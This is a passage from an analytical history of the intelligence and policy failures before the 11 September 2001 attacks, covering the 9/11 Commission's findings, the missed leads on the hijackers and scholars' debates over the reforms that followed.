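Instead of the president's brief, the attorney general, the FBI director and Clarke received a less sensitive version that the CIA wrote for a larger group of officials. The next day's edition of that version had the same headline but left out the hijackings, the surveillance in New York, the telephone call and the 70 investigations. The National Security Council held no meeting about the article. The Commission found no sign that Bush and his senior advisers discussed an al-Qaeda attack in the United States again before 11 September.

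### Action abroad and at home

The government's warnings led to considerable action overseas. On 21 June the military command for the Middle East raised the protection of its troops in six countries to the highest level. The Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed its embassy in Yemen. Operations against al-Qaeda cells followed in 20 countries, and foreign governments detained several suspects. The Commission thought these operations might have averted attacks on two or three American embassies. Before Bush attended a summit in Genoa in July, Italy closed the airspace over the city and placed anti-aircraft batteries at its airport.

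At home, the FBI sent a message to federal agencies and local police on 2 July, asking them to be extremely vigilant. The FBI suggested no specific measures and said it had no information about a credible threat of attack in the United States. On 19 July the FBI's acting director, Thomas Pickard, told the heads of his field offices to have teams ready to collect evidence if an attack took place. He did not ask them to find out whether anyone in their area was planning one.

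Rice believed that the FBI had ordered its 56 field offices to step up surveillance of suspected terrorists. The FBI could find no record of such an order. In April it had asked the offices for information on Sunni extremists, but had not mentioned a threat inside the United States or asked for surveillance. John Ashcroft, the attorney general, also assumed that the FBI was doing what was necessary, and later admitted that this had been a dangerous assumption. Kimmel and Short had made the same kind of assumption about each other in Hawaii.

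The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulated airline security, could have ordered stricter checks at airports and new precautions on aircraft, but it introduced no new security measures. It held 27 special security briefings for airlines between May and the attacks. Two covered hijackings overseas, and none covered suicide hijackings or the use of aircraft as weapons. The FAA did mention suicide hijackings in a CD-ROM presentation it gave airlines and airports before the attacks, but added that there was no sign of any group considering them.

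### The meeting of 5 July

Clarke's group tried to alert the domestic agencies. On 5 July he met representatives of the FAA, the immigration and customs services, the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the FBI and the CIA. The CIA's briefing on the threat concentrated on targets overseas.

Those who attended remembered being told not to pass the information on. They took this to mean that they could tell their superiors but could not send warnings to their staff at airports, ports and borders. A National Security Council official, however, remembered that they were told to take the information back to their agencies and "do what you can" with it, within the limits of its secrecy. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to her field offices, but she never received one.

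Even if the official's memory is correct, nobody asked the agencies what they planned to do or told them what the White House expected. Roger Cressey, a member of Clarke's staff, explained that agencies working overseas did not need such instructions, because they had dealt with similar threats before and had a "playbook". The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to write one.

Four days later, apparently as a result of the meeting, 37 officials from 27 agencies and organisations gathered to discuss the security of federal buildings. They too were told to be extremely vigilant, and were left to decide whether their agencies needed more protection.

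On 15 September, Clarke wrote to Rice that the domestic agencies had known his group expected a major attack, possibly in the United States. He may well have been right, but the agencies could have known this without knowing what to do about it. The meeting brought them to belief, the fourth step in the chain, but no decision followed, and no one became the case owner for a possible attack at home.

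### Between foreign and domestic threats

The Commission attributed the difference in response to how the government divided its work. The foreign intelligence agencies looked for threats to Americans overseas, while the domestic agencies waited for evidence about sleeper cells, terrorists already settled in the United States. The attackers were foreigners who had entered the country to carry out the plot, and the Commission concluded that "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets".

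The White House did not close this gap. Stephen Hadley, Rice's deputy, said he and Rice had not thought it was their job to coordinate the domestic agencies and had relied on Clarke's group to connect foreign and domestic threats. The group passed on the warning but gave no directions. The air defence command had a similar gap. Its planners occasionally considered hijacked aircraft, but only ones arriving from overseas, and assumed they would have time to send up fighters.

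Officials also had a reasonable argument for concentrating on other countries, since the most specific reports concerned targets there. When a report did not name a place, they presumed it meant somewhere overseas, although they did not rule out the United States. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they saw an 80% chance of a major attack in the next few months, and a 90% chance that such an attack would happen abroad. That leaves an 8% chance of an attack at home, which would be enough for the minister in the island example to send his battalion. Officials could therefore have been right about the most likely location and still wrong to do so little in the United States, just as Washington was right to expect an attack on the Philippines in 1941.

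### A method that nobody applied

The idea of using an aircraft as a weapon predated 2001. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a later chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, lists several examples. In 1994 an Algerian group hijacked an airliner, possibly to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. In 1995 one of the men behind a plot to bomb airliners told the Philippine authorities that he had discussed flying a plane into the CIA's headquarters.

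In 1998 Clarke ran a paper exercise in which terrorists seized a small jet in Atlanta, loaded it with explosives and flew it towards Washington. Pentagon representatives said they could send up fighters but would need the president's instructions on what the pilots were allowed to do, and there was no procedure for getting those instructions. The exercise did not settle the problem. In 1999 the FAA's intelligence office listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might attempt, but judged it unlikely because hijackers who killed themselves could not negotiate for the release of prisoners.

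The Commission asked specialists how intelligence agencies had tried to avoid surprise since Pearl Harbor. Almost all the agencies' methods shared four steps, and the Commission checked whether anyone had applied those steps to hijacked aircraft.

| Step | What the Commission found |
|---|---|
| Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The Counterterrorist Center did not analyse how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, or study the problem from their point of view. |
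| Choose indicators for the most dangerous possibilities | The Center chose none for this kind of attack. |
| Collect intelligence on those indicators where possible | The Center did not propose this, and the officials who set priorities for collection did not require it. |
| Adopt defences that would deflect the attack or give earlier warning of it | Neither the intelligence agencies nor aviation security experts analysed the defences as a whole. |

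Each step would have made the next one easier. An analyst who tried to plan the attack from al-Qaeda's point of view would soon have seen that it was difficult to find someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Terrorists had never had such a pilot. Suspected terrorists learning to fly large jets would therefore have been a warning sign to look for. If the agencies had been collecting information on this, they would have had a reason to connect two FBI reports that summer, one about flight students in Arizona and the other about the arrest of Zacarias Moussaoui in Minnesota.

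The Commission concluded that the methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". The one important exception was al-Qaeda's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which analysts had studied using these methods. Responsibility for warning of terrorist attacks had also moved from a specialist, the national intelligence officer for warning, to the Counterterrorist Center.

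In *Intelligence reorganization in the wake of 9/11 didn't make us any safer*, Paul Pillar (2021), a former deputy chief of the Center, rejects the Commission's complaint about a lack of imagination. He points out that people had already imagined and attempted attacks with hijacked aircraft. He thinks the hard part is working out which of many imaginable methods a terrorist will use, and where.

That is a fair objection to the first three steps. A 1995 national estimate had named the White House, the Capitol, Wall Street, power grids, sports arenas and civil aviation as vulnerable. Analysts who drew up indicators for all of these would have had a very long list and probably many false alarms. The Commission, writing after the attacks, knew which item on the list to test. Clarke also thought a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, since there were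 tens or even hundreds of thousands of warnings about terrorism.

The objection is weaker against the fourth step. Stronger cockpit doors and more thorough searches of suspicious passengers would have made any hijacking harder, including one to bargain for prisoners. Officials had been receiving reports of that danger since 1998, so the FAA did not need to predict a suicide attack to justify these measures.

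### The millennium alert

The government had responded much better eighteen months earlier. In the last weeks of December 1999, the FBI, which normally shared almost nothing, circulated information about terrorism widely. Some intelligence reached local police departments and airport managers who had never seen such material. Senior officials and leaders of both houses of Congress paid frequent attention to the danger, especially the danger inside the United States.

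The Commission gave two main reasons. People were already nervous that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000, and everyone knew about the terrorist threat. Jordan had arrested 16 al-Qaeda terrorists, two of them American citizens, who were planning bombings there. Soon afterwards a US customs agent stopped Ahmed Ressam as he brought explosives across the border from Canada, apparently to blow up Los Angeles airport. His arrest dominated the television news for a week, and worried citizens flooded FBI offices with calls. The Commission thought this shared information was at least as important as the fear about computers. In the summer of 2001, by contrast, newspapers and television carried very little about terrorism beyond the trials of people already caught, and almost everything else was secret.

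Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the difference, since the people at the 5 July meeting believed they could not warn their own field staff. Officials' own sense of danger does not explain it. The head of the Counterterrorist Center rated the threat at 8 out of 10 in December 1999 and 7 in May 2001, and the reports grew more alarming after May.

But Ressam's arrest also proved that there was a plot on American soil and gave the FBI a suspect and accomplices to investigate. In July 2001, Clarke could have published only vague reports of something big, probably overseas. Because the publicity and the evidence arrived together in 1999, comparing the two periods cannot show how much either would have achieved alone. The arrest is also not evidence of what a mobilised government can do, because in the Commission's account it helped cause the mobilisation.

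The 1999 alert also had a natural end, so officials could work as hard as they could for a few weeks, knowing that the most dangerous date would pass. According to *Reflections on Readings on 9/11, Iraq WMD, and Detention and Interrogation Program* (Petersen, 2017), a CIA veteran's review of the literature, stopping the millennium plot used up all the Counterterrorist Center's money for the year. The 2001 warnings began in the spring, and no one knew when they would end. A government can't easily keep up an emergency effort with no known end, which is a reason to prefer lasting measures such as reinforced cockpit doors.

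### Intelligence failure or policy failure?

The Commission found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Petersen points out that its report does not contain the phrase "intelligence failure", but several intelligence veterans thought the Commission had given their agencies too little credit.

Pillar calls the agencies' work on al-Qaeda a strategic success. In their annual assessment in early 2001, they ranked international terrorism, and bin Laden's group in particular, as the greatest threat to the country's security. They lacked tactical warning of the plot, but a terrorist group's innermost planning is always among the hardest things to discover. In Columbia University Press' *Paul Pillar on the Pretend Fix of U.S. Intelligence*, he accuses the Commission's staff of creating a different impression by leaving out much of the agencies' accurate work. Michael Morell,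 another CIA veteran, said in CBS News' *Michael Morell on 9/11, the CIA and Afghanistan, Part 1* that the agency had never warned about anything more loudly or persistently.

Stephen Marrin, a scholar of intelligence, went further and called the attacks a policy failure. He argues that analysts described the danger well, and that the leaders of both the Clinton and Bush administrations understood it but did not act strongly enough. Reviewers discuss his argument in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 6* (2011). Betts took a similar position in his later book. Moretti's *From Pearl Harbor to the Paris Attacks* quotes Betts's judgement that when a political system has ample but imperfect warning and decides against costly defences, policy is at least as much to blame as intelligence.

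Presidents Clinton and Bush and their advisers told the Commission they had understood that bin Laden was dangerous. But the Commission, judging by how slowly they made policy, did not believe they had grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. Before September 2001 al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and some officials still saw it as an especially nasty version of a familiar problem. A week before the attacks, Clarke was still asking Rice whether the government thought al-Qaeda was "a big deal", and even he asked her to imagine hundreds of deaths rather than thousands.

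The Commission blamed this partly on the intelligence agencies. They had produced many good papers on particular subjects, but no complete account of bin Laden's strategy or the scale of the threat. Their last national estimate on terrorism, a 1997 update, mentioned bin Laden in only three sentences and did not mention al-Qaeda. In July 2001 the Counterterrorist Center set up a branch for strategic assessments, whose chief started work on 10 September.

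Marrin considers this reasoning circular. The Commission assumes that leaders who understood the threat would have acted, then treats their inaction as proof that they had not understood it. He also doubts that another national estimate would have helped. The 1995 and 1997 estimates had little effect on policy, and the government mobilised in December 1999 without a new one.

Marrin's point about the estimate is persuasive, but his charge of circularity is only partly fair. Clarke's note and the thin 1997 estimate both predate the attacks, so they are evidence of how officials saw the threat, independent of what those officials later failed to do. Marrin's own explanation is harder to test. He suggests that leaders who saw no good way to defeat al-Qaeda played down the danger in their own minds. Joshua Rovner, a reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, objects that leaders who did this unconsciously would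 leave no trace in their papers, so historians would have to infer it from their inaction, repeating the Commission's mistake.

Politics may also partly explain why the Commission spread blame evenly. According to Petersen, Richard Posner, a federal judge, believed that members from two parties could not have agreed on a unanimous report without appearing to blame the Clinton and Bush administrations equally.

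James Wirtz, another reviewer, argues that Bush could have stopped the hijackings by grounding every airliner, but that the public, having seen no attack, would have ridiculed him for overreacting. Wirtz adds that the administration never explored more modest measures, and that nobody had shown leaders how poorly prepared the country was. At least a dozen studies in the previous decade had described the weaknesses of American intelligence and law enforcement, but no one had combined their findings with the warnings about al-Qaeda. A leader who knows about the threat but not about the weak defences may assume, as Bush did about the 70 investigations, that the existing effort is enough.

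Leaders did have strategic warning of an al-Qaeda attack, as the agencies' defenders say, but they had much less warning of an attack inside the United States and very little of one from the air. Noise only partly excuses the lack of a domestic response. Rizopoulos (2002) was unconvinced by Betts's use of that explanation for 2001, and the domestic agencies had already received the main message by 5 July despite the noise.

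A bolder policy towards al-Qaeda abroad would not necessarily have helped either. Clarke admitted that his own policy advice would not have prevented the attacks, even if the new administration had accepted it at once. The fourth step of the Commission's method, finding and fixing weak points in the country's own defences, was more promising, but the Commission found that nobody in the government had taken on the job of looking for them. Analysts could not order stronger cockpit doors, and the FAA waited for a specific, credible threat before it acted.

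## The 9/11 leads that no one managed

The warnings of summer 2001 were vague, but several agencies held specific information about individual terrorists. Three of the 19 hijackers had come to the intelligence agencies' attention before the attacks, according to the staff of the joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees. Two of them, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, had lived in California under their own names and were on the plane that hit the Pentagon. The CIA had known since January 2000 that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States, but nobody began looking for him there until late August 2001.

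### From Malaysia to Los Angeles

In late 1999 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, learned that men called Nawaf, Khalid and Salem were involved in a planned trip to Malaysia. Officials suspected that they belonged to "an operational cadre" of terrorists. The NSA's own database held Nawaf's surname, but the agency saw its job as answering other agencies' questions, and none of them asked it to identify him. The 9/11 Commission later established that, with the surname, the State Department could quickly have found that it had issued visas to Nawaf and Khalid in the same Saudi city on almost the same day.

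CIA officers soon identified Khalid as Mihdhar. By 5 January 2000 CIA headquarters had a photocopy of his passport, which contained the American visa, and knew that he had named New York as his destination when he applied for it.

The fullest account of what happened next is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2004), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. That morning an FBI agent on loan to the CIA's bin Laden unit, whom the investigators call Dwight, drafted a message giving the FBI these details. He needed a supervisor's permission to send it. At about 4 p.m. a CIA desk officer added a note to hold the message "for now", on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About three hours later the same desk officer cabled CIA stations that the FBI had received copies of Mihdhar's travel documents. The next week Dwight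 asked the deputy chief whether the message was "a no go" or he should redo it. Investigators found no reply.

None of the people involved remembered the message when investigators asked. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General could not find out why the CIA had held it back, and concluded that the FBI did not learn about the visa until August 2001. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) offers one explanation, that the draft apparently had the wrong format or needed editing. The CIA's investigators could neither confirm nor rule out that the documents had reached the FBI some other way, but they found no sign that anyone at the CIA had checked.

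The FBI had other chances to learn about the visa. A CIA officer working at FBI headquarters told two supervisors there about Mihdhar's journey, then e-mailed his colleagues a record of exactly what he had said, in case the FBI later complained. The record did not mention the visa. Four FBI employees on loan to the bin Laden unit, including Dwight, had opened cables or the draft message that mentioned the visa. One of them said nobody had explained his duties. He thought of himself as the "eyes and ears" of the FBI's New York office, and chose which cables to read by their subject lines. Another tried to read them all but could not keep up. None of the four had the authority to pass on CIA information without permission, even by telephone.

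Meanwhile Mihdhar and several other men met in Kuala Lumpur, where surveillance teams photographed them. On 8 January Mihdhar flew to Bangkok with Hazmi and a third man. The CIA's officers in Bangkok heard about the flight too late to follow the men from the airport. On 12 January the head of the bin Laden unit told his superiors that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing. Two days later he said that officials were still tracking the men, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was doing so. Thai officials had put the names the CIA knew on a watchlist in case the men tried to leave, but nobody alerted American border officials. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi flew to Los Angeles.

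In early March the CIA's Bangkok station reported that Hazmi had taken that flight. By then the CIA officer who had followed the case was no longer responsible for it. One office replied that it had read the report "with interest", but nobody told the FBI or put Hazmi on the State Department's watchlist of suspected terrorists. He and Mihdhar were living in San Diego, where they took flying lessons and opened bank accounts. Hazmi was listed in the telephone directory. In May they rented rooms in the home of an FBI informant. Mihdhar left the country in June.

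### The meeting of 11 June 2001

In October 2000 al-Qaeda bombed the USS *Cole*, an American warship, in Yemen. FBI agents from New York investigating the attack learned that a man called Khallad had helped to direct it. In January 2001 an informant shared by the CIA and the FBI identified Khallad in one of the photographs from Kuala Lumpur. Mihdhar had therefore met one of the men behind the bombing, but the CIA did not resume its search for him.

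The FBI did not learn of the identification either, and the Commission did not attribute this to hostility between the agencies. The FBI agent who worked with the informant was a friend of the CIA officer who questioned him, but the agent did not understand the informant's languages, time was short, and the CIA officer usually did not translate. The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the agent could not see.

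In May a CIA official on loan to FBI headquarters wondered where the expected attacks might happen. He remembered the Malaysian meeting and reread the cables, including those about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He concluded that "something bad was definitely up", but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not ask whether either man was in the United States. He later said that the CIA played "zone defense", with each officer covering an area, while the FBI played "man-to-man", with agents following a person. When a suspect flew from Bangkok to Los Angeles, he left one CIA officer's area and no FBI agent was assigned to follow him.

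His questions led to a meeting in New York on 11 June between the *Cole* investigators and three analysts, whom the Commission calls Jane, Dave and Mary. Jane brought three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs, hoping the agents would recognise a different suspect.

| Analyst | What they knew | Why they did not pass it on |
|---|---|---|
| Jane, FBI headquarters | Mihdhar's name, and NSA reports linking him to a suspected terrorist facility | She believed that the NSA's restrictions barred her from telling criminal investigators. |
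| Dave, CIA | Mihdhar's visa and planned trip to New York, Hazmi's flight, and Khallad's presence in Malaysia | He believed he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. |
| Mary, FBI, on loan to the CIA | Little, since she had not yet studied the case | She had nothing to pass on. |

The agents asked why someone had followed these men and where the other photographs were. Dave volunteered nothing, and Jane assumed he would have spoken up if he knew the answers. The agents already knew of the terrorist facility from an earlier investigation, so learning of Mihdhar's link to it would have made them very interested in him. But they left without a reason to look for him. Two days later he obtained a new American visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

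### The search marked routine

The CIA official at the FBI also asked Mary to go through the Malaysian material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found a cable about the visa that day. On 21 August she found the report of Hazmi's flight and understood at once what it meant. The next day, the immigration service told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July. It had no record of Hazmi leaving, but Mary and Jane assumed he had left with Mihdhar the year before. On 24 August both names went onto the State Department's watchlist, more than 19 months after the CIA had learned about the visa. A watchlist helps officials stop people at embassies and borders, but both men were already in the country.

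Jane took charge of the search in the United States. On 28 August she sent the New York office a lead, the FBI's term for a request that another office take a particular action. She told an agent there that she wanted him to start as soon as possible, but she labelled the lead "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond, until the last week of September.

One of the *Cole* agents read the lead and wanted to join the search. Jane told him he could not because of "the wall", rules that restricted what FBI intelligence agents could share with criminal investigators and prosecutors. The rules were meant partly to stop prosecutors from using intelligence warrants to build criminal cases. After consulting the FBI's national security lawyers, she told him only intelligence agents could look for Mihdhar or even attend an interview with him. The agent replied angrily that "someday someone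 will die" and that the public would not understand why the FBI had held back.

The Commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. The agent could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, which was already open, and the NSA had approved sharing its information with the agent. Because of this misunderstanding, the people who knew most about al-Qaeda and about finding suspects stayed out of the search.

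The New York office gave the search to one intelligence agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local criminal and driving-licence records and the hotel that Mihdhar had named when he entered the country. On 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles, where Mihdhar had first arrived. Nobody appears to have told senior managers at the FBI or the CIA about the search.

### The Phoenix memo and Zacarias Moussaoui

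On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix, Arizona, wrote to headquarters and the New York office that bin Laden might be sending students to American aviation schools. *The FBI's Handling of the Phoenix Electronic Communication* (Hill, 2002) describes how headquarters dealt with his memo. The agent discussed ten people under FBI investigation. He proposed listing the schools, contacting them, discussing his theory with other agencies and seeking authority to obtain visa information on students. He was worried about bombs and ordinary hijackings and had not imagined suicide pilots.

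FBI headquarters gave the memo to an employee because hers was the first name on the address list that was not a supervisor's. She and a colleague in the bin Laden unit closed the lead on 7 August, intending to return to it later. The colleague had discussed with others whether collecting the visa information would be legal, but none of them asked the FBI's lawyers. Agents in New York thought the memo was speculative. They already knew that men linked to bin Laden had trained as pilots in the United States, and believed bin Laden needed the pilots to move people and goods around Afghanistan.

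Five weeks after the memo, the FBI's Minneapolis office began investigating Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747 although he knew little about flying. The agent on the case suspected a hijacking plot. Immigration officers arrested Moussaoui for overstaying his visa. The agents wanted to search his laptop, but to get an intelligence warrant they had to link him to a foreign power, which could include a terrorist group. French officials connected him to a rebel leader in Chechnya, but FBI headquarters thought this link was not enough. When a Minneapolis supervisor said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center, an agent at headquarters replied that this was not going to happen.

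Better evidence about Moussaoui came too late. Two days after the attacks, Britain reported that he had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. Ahmed Ressam, whom customs officers had caught with explosives in 1999, also recognised him from the camps in Afghanistan. The Commission thought either piece of information would have been enough to get the warrant.

On 23 August George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, received a briefing on the Moussaoui case titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as the FBI's case and did not raise it with the FBI or the White House. But Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, did not hear about Moussaoui until 11 September.

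By late August the Phoenix memo, the Moussaoui case and the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi were all in one section of FBI headquarters. Hill found no sign that anyone there had considered them together.

### "Everyone had the job"

The Commission listed ten missed opportunities. The count depends on what qualifies as one, and the DOJ Office of the Inspector General identified five occasions on which the FBI could have learned about Mihdhar and Hazmi. The Commission also asked who was responsible for managing their case, and reported that one answer was "everyone had the job". James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's operations, told it that everyone involved was responsible. In his view the field offices were in charge and headquarters supported them, although he also said that the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage "all the moving parts". The head of the bin Laden unit, which was part of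 the Center, did not think it was his job to tell people what to do. After the men vanished in Bangkok, the case lapsed without anyone deciding to drop it. The unit's staff were exhausted from the millennium alert and did not notice.

No one was in charge of the case as a whole. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team.

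According to the CIA Office of Inspector General, 50 to 60 people read at least one of six cables about the two men's travel between January and March 2000. If each of 50 readers had independently had a one in twenty chance of making sure the FBI knew, the chance that at least one would do so would have been about 92%. But the readers' decisions were not independent. Each could assume that somebody closer to the case was dealing with it, and anyone who saw the desk officer's cable had been assured in writing that the FBI already had the documents. Sending the cables to more people would not have removed these reasons for doing nothing.

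The readers also had instructions. In December 1999 the Counterterrorist Center had reminded every CIA field office of its duty to put suspected terrorists on the watchlist, and had explained how. The inspector general blamed excessive workload, mismanagement and "ambiguities about responsibilities". The CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* disputes these findings and reports serious problems with almost every charge the respondents had been able to check.

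### Sharing, assigning and compelling

About half of the occasions on the Commission's list were failures to share information, which is how accounts of 9/11 often describe all of them. On five of the ten, the CIA had information about Mihdhar, Hazmi or Khallad that did not reach the FBI's investigators. At the New York meeting, for instance, a clear rule allowing Dave to answer the agents' questions might have been enough to get the information to them.

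Sharing information would not have helped when nobody was responsible for using it. The report of Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles reached the bin Laden unit, which had the authority to act on it, after the officer on the case had stopped working on it. Similarly, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, was already under indictment for an earlier plot, so the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had assigned his case to a branch that tracked down fugitives. In June 2001 a source reported that he was recruiting people to travel to the United States for bin Laden. The branch could try to catch him, but no unit was responsible for working out what he was planning.

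In other cases somebody had the job but could not make others cooperate. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior officials about al-Qaeda, "We are at war", and asked that the agencies spare no resources or people. The director of the NSA thought the memorandum applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies. Tenet was nominally in charge of all the intelligence agencies, but he did not control their budgets. FBI headquarters had the same difficulty with its own field offices. In 1999 it asked 24 of them to look into aviation students because of a report about another terrorist group, and they did little or nothing. A former unit chief told Hill's team that headquarters usually backed down when field offices objected to its requests.

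Tenet's lack of authority only partly excuses him. The CIA Office of Inspector General found that he could move some money and staff between agencies. In the five years before the attacks he used this power six times to transfer money to the CIA, but he never used it to provide money or staff for programmes directed at al-Qaeda.

None of these faults explains why Jane's lead was marked "Routine". By 28 August the FBI knew that Mihdhar was probably in the country, and an agent with the authority to search would soon be looking for him. But the people handling the lead lacked a sense of urgency because they did not connect it with the threat reports that were alarming their superiors. This failure is closer to Wohlstetter's point about expectations. A case owner could have made the same mistake, but someone responsible for both the search and the threat reports would have been less likely to.

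### Would any of it have stopped the attacks?

The Commission doubted that putting Mihdhar and Hazmi on the watchlist would have prevented the attacks by itself. Neither was a pilot, and al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to get into the country. If the FBI had let them in and followed them, it might have learned much more, but it might also have lost track of them. By late August 2001, finding them in time would have taken luck as well as skill.

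FBI witnesses said that even if agents had found Mihdhar, they could only have followed him onto the plane. The Commission disagreed, because the government could have held Mihdhar and Hazmi for immigration violations or as witnesses in the *Cole* case. It thought detaining them could have derailed the plot. It did not think that acting on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, but the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously a month later. A full investigation of Moussaoui might have led to Ramzi Binalshibh, who had sent him money and was central to the plot, but only with quick and substantial help from Germany. Publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might also have disrupted the attack.

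Better management could still have made a difference, despite these doubts about each step. If each of the ten opportunities had offered a 10% chance of stopping the plot (an invented figure), and if they had been independent, the chance that at least one would have worked would be 65%. They were not independent, since seven concerned the same small group of men and the agencies tended to miss them for the same reasons, so the combined chance in this example is probably between 10% and 65%. The CIA Office of Inspector General found no "silver bullet", but thought that earlier watchlisting could have kept Mihdhar from returning in July 2001.

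### Zegart: why the agencies had not changed

The Commission's diagnosis doesn't explain why such obvious gaps had lasted so long. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart argues that the agencies failed to adapt when the Cold War ended. They had spent forty years watching the Soviet Union and had little practice in keeping foreign terrorists out of the country. One CIA employee told congressional investigators that even the bin Laden unit had no duty to put people like Mihdhar on the watchlist. The December 1999 reminder shows that the employee was mistaken, which supports Zegart's view that habits and incentives can matter more than written rules.

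Zegart's main evidence comes from 12 unclassified studies of intelligence and counterterrorism, published between 1991 and 2001, which made 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. The government fully implemented 35 of them, about one in ten, and took no action on 268. She found that many of the recommendations concerned the same weaknesses that investigators identified after the attacks. This was not hindsight, because the studies were written before the attacks. However, the low adoption rate is weaker evidence than it looks without a comparison to how often other parts of government follow the advice they receive.

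She gives three reasons why reform failed. Organisations find it hard to change themselves. Presidents, members of Congress and officials usually have little to gain personally from changing them. And power in the American government is so divided that opponents of a new law have many chances to block it. The FBI declared terrorism its top priority in 1998, yet only 6% of its staff were working on counterterrorism when the attacks came.

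Zegart uses this account to argue against blaming individual leaders. Clarke believed that daily meetings of senior officials in 2001 would have brought out what junior FBI agents knew, as he thought similar meetings had done in December 1999. Zegart replies that the 1999 meetings did not lead to Ressam's arrest, because the customs officer who stopped him relied on her training and experience, and her agency was not on heightened alert.

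This reply is convincing about the arrest but weaker on what followed, when senior officials were pressing the agencies to follow up Ressam's contacts. Clarke's argument also fits August 2001 fairly well. If Pickard had expected questions at the White House every morning, he would have had a reason to ask his staff about new cases, including the Moussaoui investigation, which was less than a month old. But relying on the most senior officials to ask the right question every day still leaves open who manages a case when their attention is elsewhere.

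If Zegart is right, the same obstacles should also hamper reform after a disaster. She points to Robert Mueller, who became FBI director a week before the attacks and had political support, money and a good reputation inside the bureau. By February 2005 he had spent $170 million on an electronic case-file system that did not work.

### A center and a director

The Commission proposed two main changes to how the government organised intelligence. A national counterterrorism center would bring together what all the agencies knew about terrorism and plan joint operations. It would assign tasks to particular agencies and track whether they had carried them out. This was meant to provide the overall management that the 9/11 leads had lacked. A national intelligence director would oversee all the intelligence agencies and have more control over their budgets than Tenet had, which was meant to give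 the director the authority to make them cooperate.

Congress adopted many of the proposals, with changes, in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. John Negroponte headed the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (Reveron, 2007, *Review Essay*).

Falkenrath (2004), in *The 9/11 Commission Report*, admired the Commission's history of the plot but argued that its recommendations did not follow from that history. This criticism is too harsh on the proposed counterterrorism center, because the Mihdhar case shows what can happen when nobody plans across agencies. It is more persuasive about the proposed director, because several of the worst lapses happened within a single agency, including the held message at the CIA and the closed Phoenix lead at the FBI. A new official above both agencies would have been even further from these lapses than Tenet and Pickard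 were.

The federal judge Richard Posner made the broadest case against the reforms. According to the Hoover Institution, which co-published his book *Preventing Surprise Attacks*, he believed that the Commission and Congress exaggerated the benefits of centralising control over intelligence. *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) reports that Posner concluded governments had probably already done all they could to prevent serious surprise attacks, and that reform could solve some problems while making others worse. In a later book, which the CIA's *Review Uncertain Shield* quotes, he wrote that "most intelligence failures are not failures of organization".

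Posner denied that the lack of a single person in charge of intelligence was why the clues had remained scattered. Postrel's *Dynamist Dissent on the 9/11 Commission* quotes two of the reasons he gave instead: there is too much information for any database or network of databases to hold and analyse, and agencies have legitimate reasons to keep some of it secret.

Neither reason fits the Mihdhar case well. The important facts would have filled half a page, and Mary found them in four weeks of spare time once somebody asked her to look. Secrecy kept the *Cole* agents out of the August search, but the NSA had already agreed to let them use its information.

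Posner's point about volume is a stronger objection to giving every lead an owner. Hill reported that the FBI's counterterrorism division later found 68,000 outstanding leads, some from 1995. Staff may have dealt with many of them without recording it. But if each needed one day's work, 100 people would take almost three years to clear them. An office that cannot follow every lead has to choose, and the people choosing in August 2001 thought that Mihdhar could wait 30 days.

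Centralising those choices could also make a mistake harder to correct, which was part of Betts's objection to consolidating agencies. The New York agents had a plausible explanation for bin Laden's student pilots. If a single national office had adopted it, the Minneapolis agents might have found it even harder to get anyone to listen. Instead, they were able to go around FBI headquarters and ask the CIA and the FBI's offices in London and Paris for help.

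The Commission's evidence supports making someone responsible for each important case more strongly than it supports putting one person in charge of all intelligence. A mid-level officer at the CIA or the FBI could have been responsible for Mihdhar's case, with the right to see both agencies' files and instructions to keep looking until someone found him.

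## After 2001: were the explanations borne out?

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a Nigerian, tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 as it descended towards Detroit. His concealed explosive caught fire instead of exploding, injuring him and two other passengers. The National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress had created on the 9/11 Commission's advice, had existed for five years, so the plot tested the Commission's remedy as well as its explanation of the earlier failure.

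### The Detroit plot of 2009

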